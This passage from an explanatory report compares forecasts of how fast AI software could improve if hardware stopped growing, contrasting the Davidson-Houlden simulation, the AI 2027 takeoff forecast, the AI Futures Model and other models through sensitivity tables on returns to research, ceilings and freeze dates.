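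The fourfold figure is a self-report that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, while research depends on experiments as well. Rough arithmetic shows how the result changes with other inputs:

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
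| Staff productivity has a weight of one-third in research effort | 0.19 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

The last row uses the highest growth estimate the paper cites, which takes the loop past the threshold. However, research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools rose 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research, offsetting some or all of the effect of the higher growth estimate. In an accompanying note, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says nobody can yet rule out a substantial acceleration.

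The calculation also averages over the whole period, although the latest models may help more per point than earlier ones. If AI had doubled staff productivity over only the last four points, the gain would have been about 17% per point, slightly above the threshold.

With a loop strength of 0.56, AI would still speed up software progress during a dated freeze. If human staff kept growing while chips did not, their improvements would make AI more capable, and AI would then add to research effort and produce further improvements. In the long run, software would grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would with the same hiring and no help from AI. Growth would not accelerate, however, and it would fade if hiring stopped too.

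Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results it can check easily, such as making code run faster on existing chips. Some of that work has limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, if a training run splits its time equally between two processes and AI can speed up only one, making that one instantaneous would only double the run's speed. Further progress would depend on whether AI also learns to improve the other process.

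## Which assumptions separate the projections

Published projections of software progress on frozen hardware range from less than one order of magnitude to more than ten. Modellers disagree about inputs, use different equations and freeze hardware at different moments. They also use different units, which makes some projections look further apart than they are.

### Units that are easy to confuse

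In the Davidson-Houlden model, each row below describes the same amount of AI progress.

| Unit | Amount in one year of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Effective compute | Tenfold, or one OOM |
| Training efficiency | Four doublings, or 16-fold (rounded to one OOM) |
| Software, in equivalent research labour | Eight doublings, or 256-fold |
| Time needed from software alone at its old pace | Two years |

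Ten orders of magnitude of software improvement amount to about ten years of AI progress if measured in training efficiency, but only about four years if measured in equivalent research labour.

The median initial speed-up of 8 that Davidson and Houlden use applies only to software, so with compute frozen, AI as a whole advances only four times as fast as before.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a different multiplier. It compares research done with AI to research that people would do without it, starting from the same point and facing the same problems, so it does not account for those problems getting harder. If the multiplier doubles while problems become four times as hard, software improves half as fast as before.

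### The AI 2027 forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* is a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. It assumes that automated coding arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long AI would then take to reach superintelligence.

The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the work of a laboratory's best programmer 30 times faster, and the laboratory can run 30 of them per human researcher on 5% of its compute. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher. Superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

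Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long a fixed group of human researchers, using fixed chips and no AI, would need to get from each milestone to the next. They then divide that time by a speed-up that rises exponentially over the interval.

| Interval | Years people would need (median) | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
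| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. That gap is longer than the sum of the three medians because some simulations project very slow progress. The 80% interval for the date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

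The 19-year figure starts from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that, at the 2025 pace, it takes about ten years of research to build an AI equal to the laboratory's median researcher and five more to match the best one. Those five years increase the total research done by half. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the total has to increase by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of about 19. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same method would give 60 years.

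The speed-ups are also guesses, though surveys inform some of them. For the superhuman AI researcher, adding up individual sources of speed-up gave a 417-fold total, which Davidson and Houlden list among their estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and chose 25-fold, because two survey-based methods gave 24 and 26.

The one-year forecast depends most on the later multipliers. If the speed-up stopped rising at 25, the same human workloads would take about five years instead of one. A limit of 1,000 would make almost no difference. The forecast therefore assumes that research on the same chips keeps getting faster as AI becomes far better than any human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this because, in their survey, better choice of experiments made the best researchers about three times as productive as the median, and they see no sign that the benefit levels off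 at the top of the human range.

Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected less help from AI. For the second interval, three of them estimated that people would need 11.5 years, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. But they expected the interval to take one calendar year, about three times as long as in the main forecast. Those answers imply a speed-up of roughly 12 times, far below the range of 25 to 250.

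#### How much compute growth it assumes

The forecast assumes no growth in training or experiment compute after the superhuman coder arrives. Until then compute grows as usual, and the company in the scenario has the equivalent of about ten million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. People still choose the experiments when the freeze begins, so the freeze comes at an earlier stage of automation than in the Davidson-Houlden simulation.

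This calculation did not produce the scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that changing the speed of takeoff in the story would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team used the forecast to help space out the milestones, but otherwise mainly to explain its reasoning. Robots that build more robots become important in the scenario only in 2028, after superintelligence, so a freeze on hardware during 2027 fits the story reasonably well.

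#### Comparing it with the Davidson-Houlden simulation

To compare the two forecasts, Davidson and Houlden convert milestones into years of progress. They treat the superhuman coder as roughly equivalent to full automation. They estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher would rank about 100 million times higher among researchers than an AI that had just reached full automation. Using Ryan Greenblatt's guess about the value of compute, they equate that gap with six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or six years of progress. They simply assume another four years for the last step to superintelligence.

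On this conversion, the *AI 2027* median is ten years of progress in 13 months, and Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance of something faster. Over those 13 months, software would improve at about 18 times its old pace on average. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are much higher because they leave out the growing difficulty of the work.

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, which gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median. This is consistent with the 20%, because compute keeps growing in the newer model, which makes fast takeoffs more likely.

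### The projections side by side

The table counts one OOM of effective compute as one year of progress. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculations from the published equations or conversions, not results reported in the original work.

| Projection | What stops growing, and when | OOMs from software in the first year | OOMs in total | Peak pace | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
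| Davidson and Houlden, median inputs | All compute, at full automation | 4.4* | About 8 after 30 years* | Software at 11 times its old pace* | Returns fall as software nears a ceiling |
| Davidson and Houlden, all simulations | All compute, at full automation | At least 3 in 57% of runs, at least 10 in 18% | Ceiling of 6 to 16 | Not reported | Returns fall as software nears a ceiling |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, median | All compute, at the superhuman coder | About 9* | About 10 by superintelligence* | 2,000 times people working without AI | Forecast stops at superintelligence |
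| Davidson's 2023 model, if software alone accelerates | All compute, at full automation | Not reported | 2 to 3 (median) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Erdil and Barnett | Experiment compute, as AI automates research | Not reported | Less than 1 while accelerating | Not reported | Too few experiments |
| Chan and colleagues' growth equation | Compute left out, full automation | Not reported | No limit | No limit | Nothing in the equation |
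| AI Futures Model, early freeze | Training and experiment compute, start of 2027 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Run stops at superintelligence |
| AI Futures Model, later freeze | Training and experiment compute, start of 2029 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Run stops at superintelligence |

The slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is missing because compute in that scenario keeps growing, only more slowly.

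Many cells are empty because the modellers asked different questions. The AI Futures Project forecasts the dates of milestones, while Erdil and Barnett estimate how long progress could accelerate. Only Davidson and Houlden report how many orders of magnitude software would add in a year.

The totals also measure different things. Erdil and Barnett's "less than 1" covers only progress during the acceleration, so the comparable figure for the median Davidson-Houlden run is about two OOMs, not eight. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarize Davidson's 2023 estimate as a two to three OOM increase in effective compute if software alone sets off an explosion, but they don't give the time it takes.

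### Changing one input at a time

Davidson and Houlden's four-step program can vary one assumption while keeping everything else at its median. In the table, each doubling of software adds one-eighth of a year of AI progress. The last column gives the peak pace of software progress relative to its pace before automation.

| Input changed | Value | Years of progress in the first year | Years of progress after ten years | Peak pace |
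|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.4 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up (median 8) | 2 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| | 32 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 43 |
| Returns to research, r (median 1.2) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 8 |
| | 2.4 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 460 |
| Ceiling, in years of progress (median 11) | 6 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 9 |
| | 16 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p (median 0.3) | 0.15 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 9 |
| | 0.6 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 14 |
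| Substitution between labour and compute, ρ (median run 0) | −0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The initial speed-up mostly affects when progress happens. Raising it from 2 to 32 gives six times as much progress in the first year, but only about 30% more after ten years. A laboratory that starts fast uses up the available improvements sooner, so a slower one largely catches up within ten years.

The ceiling, by contrast, affects the ten-year total more than the first year. Raising it from 6 to 16 years of progress adds less than two years of progress to the first year and nearly five to the ten-year total. These figures understate the effect of a low ceiling because, on Davidson and Houlden's method, a ceiling six years of progress away also lowers the starting r to about 0.85. Changing both reduces the first year's progress from 3.4 years to 2.1.

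Returns to research (r) affect both how fast software improves and how much it improves in total. Varying r from 0.6 to 2.4 produces the widest spread in the table, even though those values cover only about the middle two-thirds of the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible. With an r of 2.4, software makes ten years of progress in under six months and has nearly reached its ceiling by the end of the year.

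At its fastest, software in that run doubles about 45 times in 16 days, which amounts to more than five years of AI progress and is hard to believe. The simulation allows this because it sets no minimum time for training a model or running an experiment. Someone who thinks r is 2.4 could still reasonably expect much less than ten years of progress in the first year.

The parameter p hardly affects the first year of the median run, because r starts near 1 and progress neither speeds up nor slows down much at first. Later, when r is well below 1, a high p makes the slowdown steeper.

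#### A limit on research speed

The last row uses the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights on labour and compute. At a ρ of −0.5, research input cannot exceed four times its old level. After the parallel-work penalty, this limits software progress to about 2.3 times its old pace. The 900-fold increase in labour on the first day already brings the pace to 2.2 times, so the AI researchers added by later improvements barely raise it.

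In this run, AI makes 0.7 years of progress in the first year, less than it made each year before automation, when laboratories were still buying chips. Changing the ceiling would make little difference, because after a decade software has advanced only two of the 11 years of progress needed to reach the median ceiling. The run assumes that better software never reduces the compute needed for experiments.

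Even the median run eventually falls behind the old trend, after leading it for about seven years. Over ten years, it makes as much progress as AI would make in 7.3 years with chips and software both improving at their earlier rates.

#### Davidson and Houlden's own charts

Davidson and Houlden chart similar comparisons, and their conclusions match these runs. For example, a more distant ceiling lets software accelerate for longer and level off higher.

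The chart for the ceiling understates its importance under the model's assumptions, because it shows distances to the ceiling of 7, 10.5 and 14 years, while the simulation draws from 6 to 16. Progress in the first year is 3.6 years at one end of the chart's range and 4.9 years at the other.

Another chart tracks r during each run. A high starting r falls fastest because software approaches its limits sooner, and the run that starts with the highest r has the lowest after one year. Over that year, r falls from 2.4 to about 0.15 in one run, from 1.2 to about 0.7 in another, and from 0.6 to about 0.5 in a third.

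They publish no chart that varies p or ρ. Omitting p does little harm to the one-year forecast, but omitting ρ hides the assumption that sceptics dispute most.

### Disagreements about values

The dispute between the *AI 2027* forecast and the Davidson-Houlden simulation is largely about r. Kokotajlo and Lifland infer an r of about 4 from their guess at the gap between the median researcher and the best one. The AI Futures Project later said the older model used 2.77 and 1.56 at different points.

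The three models are easier to compare by the time each doubling of the research speed-up takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. This ratio is 2^(1/r − 1). The figures do not account for the limits of software.

| Model | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* takeoff model | About 0.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden, median | 0.89 |
| AI Futures Model, median, improvements in research taste only | 1.2 |

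Progress accelerates in the first two models and slows in the third. The first and third come from largely the same team, which lowered its estimate mainly after looking at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. That reduction is more than twice the gap between the *AI 2027* model and Davidson and Houlden's.

Raising r to 2.4 makes the Davidson-Houlden simulation as fast as Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* forecast, even though that forecast starts with a smaller speed-up. Published estimates of r vary too widely to rule out either 2.4 or the simulation's original, lower value.

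Modellers also disagree about how much software efficiency can improve. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model limits the improvement to a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs), while Davidson's 2023 model allows 12 OOMs. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's limit far too low. Both limits are measured from the software that existed when the modellers wrote, so a laboratory would have made some of these gains before full automation.

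### Disagreements about equations

Whether labour can replace experiments depends on the formula for research input, so better estimates of r would not settle it. Some apparent disagreements about r are also about what a model can represent. Researchers usually measure progress by how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to measure how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new result. Sometimes no amount would be enough. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs.

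Davidson and Houlden double their estimate of r to allow for better capabilities, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is too little. But if old methods could never reach some capabilities, software efficiency would be the wrong measure and no finite adjustment would be right. For a similar reason, the AI Futures Project now models research taste directly rather than measuring better research skill in parallel workers, which it considers a much less natural unit. That approach still requires an assumption about the value of better taste beyond the human range, where there are no data.

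In GATE, investment from the wider economy drives software progress, whereas in Davidson's model more efficient software directly supplies more research labour. GATE's assumption weakens the feedback loop that a hardware freeze is meant to isolate, so it produces a slower takeoff than Davidson's model, although its timelines to automation are somewhat shorter.

The AI Futures Project's newer model puts the superhuman coder about five years later than the comparable version of its *AI 2027* timelines model. The project attributes about one year each to updated parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the addition of experiment compute as an input. The remaining two years come from a smaller effect of early automation, partly because the old equations mistakenly left out diminishing returns. These figures describe the time until automation while compute grows,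 so they do not measure the effect of a freeze, but they show that a forecast can shift by years without a change in the estimate of r.

### Disagreements about the date

The date of the freeze can matter more than any input in the Davidson-Houlden equations. *Takeoff Forecast* stops compute growth in March 2027 and projects superintelligence in April 2028. The early-freeze run of the AI Futures Model stops compute growth in January 2027, but it projects the Automated Coder only in 2039 and superintelligence well over five years after that.

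Kokotajlo's views shaped both projections. The projections are so far apart mainly because the 2025 forecast assumes AI has already automated coding by the time new chips stop arriving, while in the later run people still have years of coding and research to do on a fixed stock of hardware.
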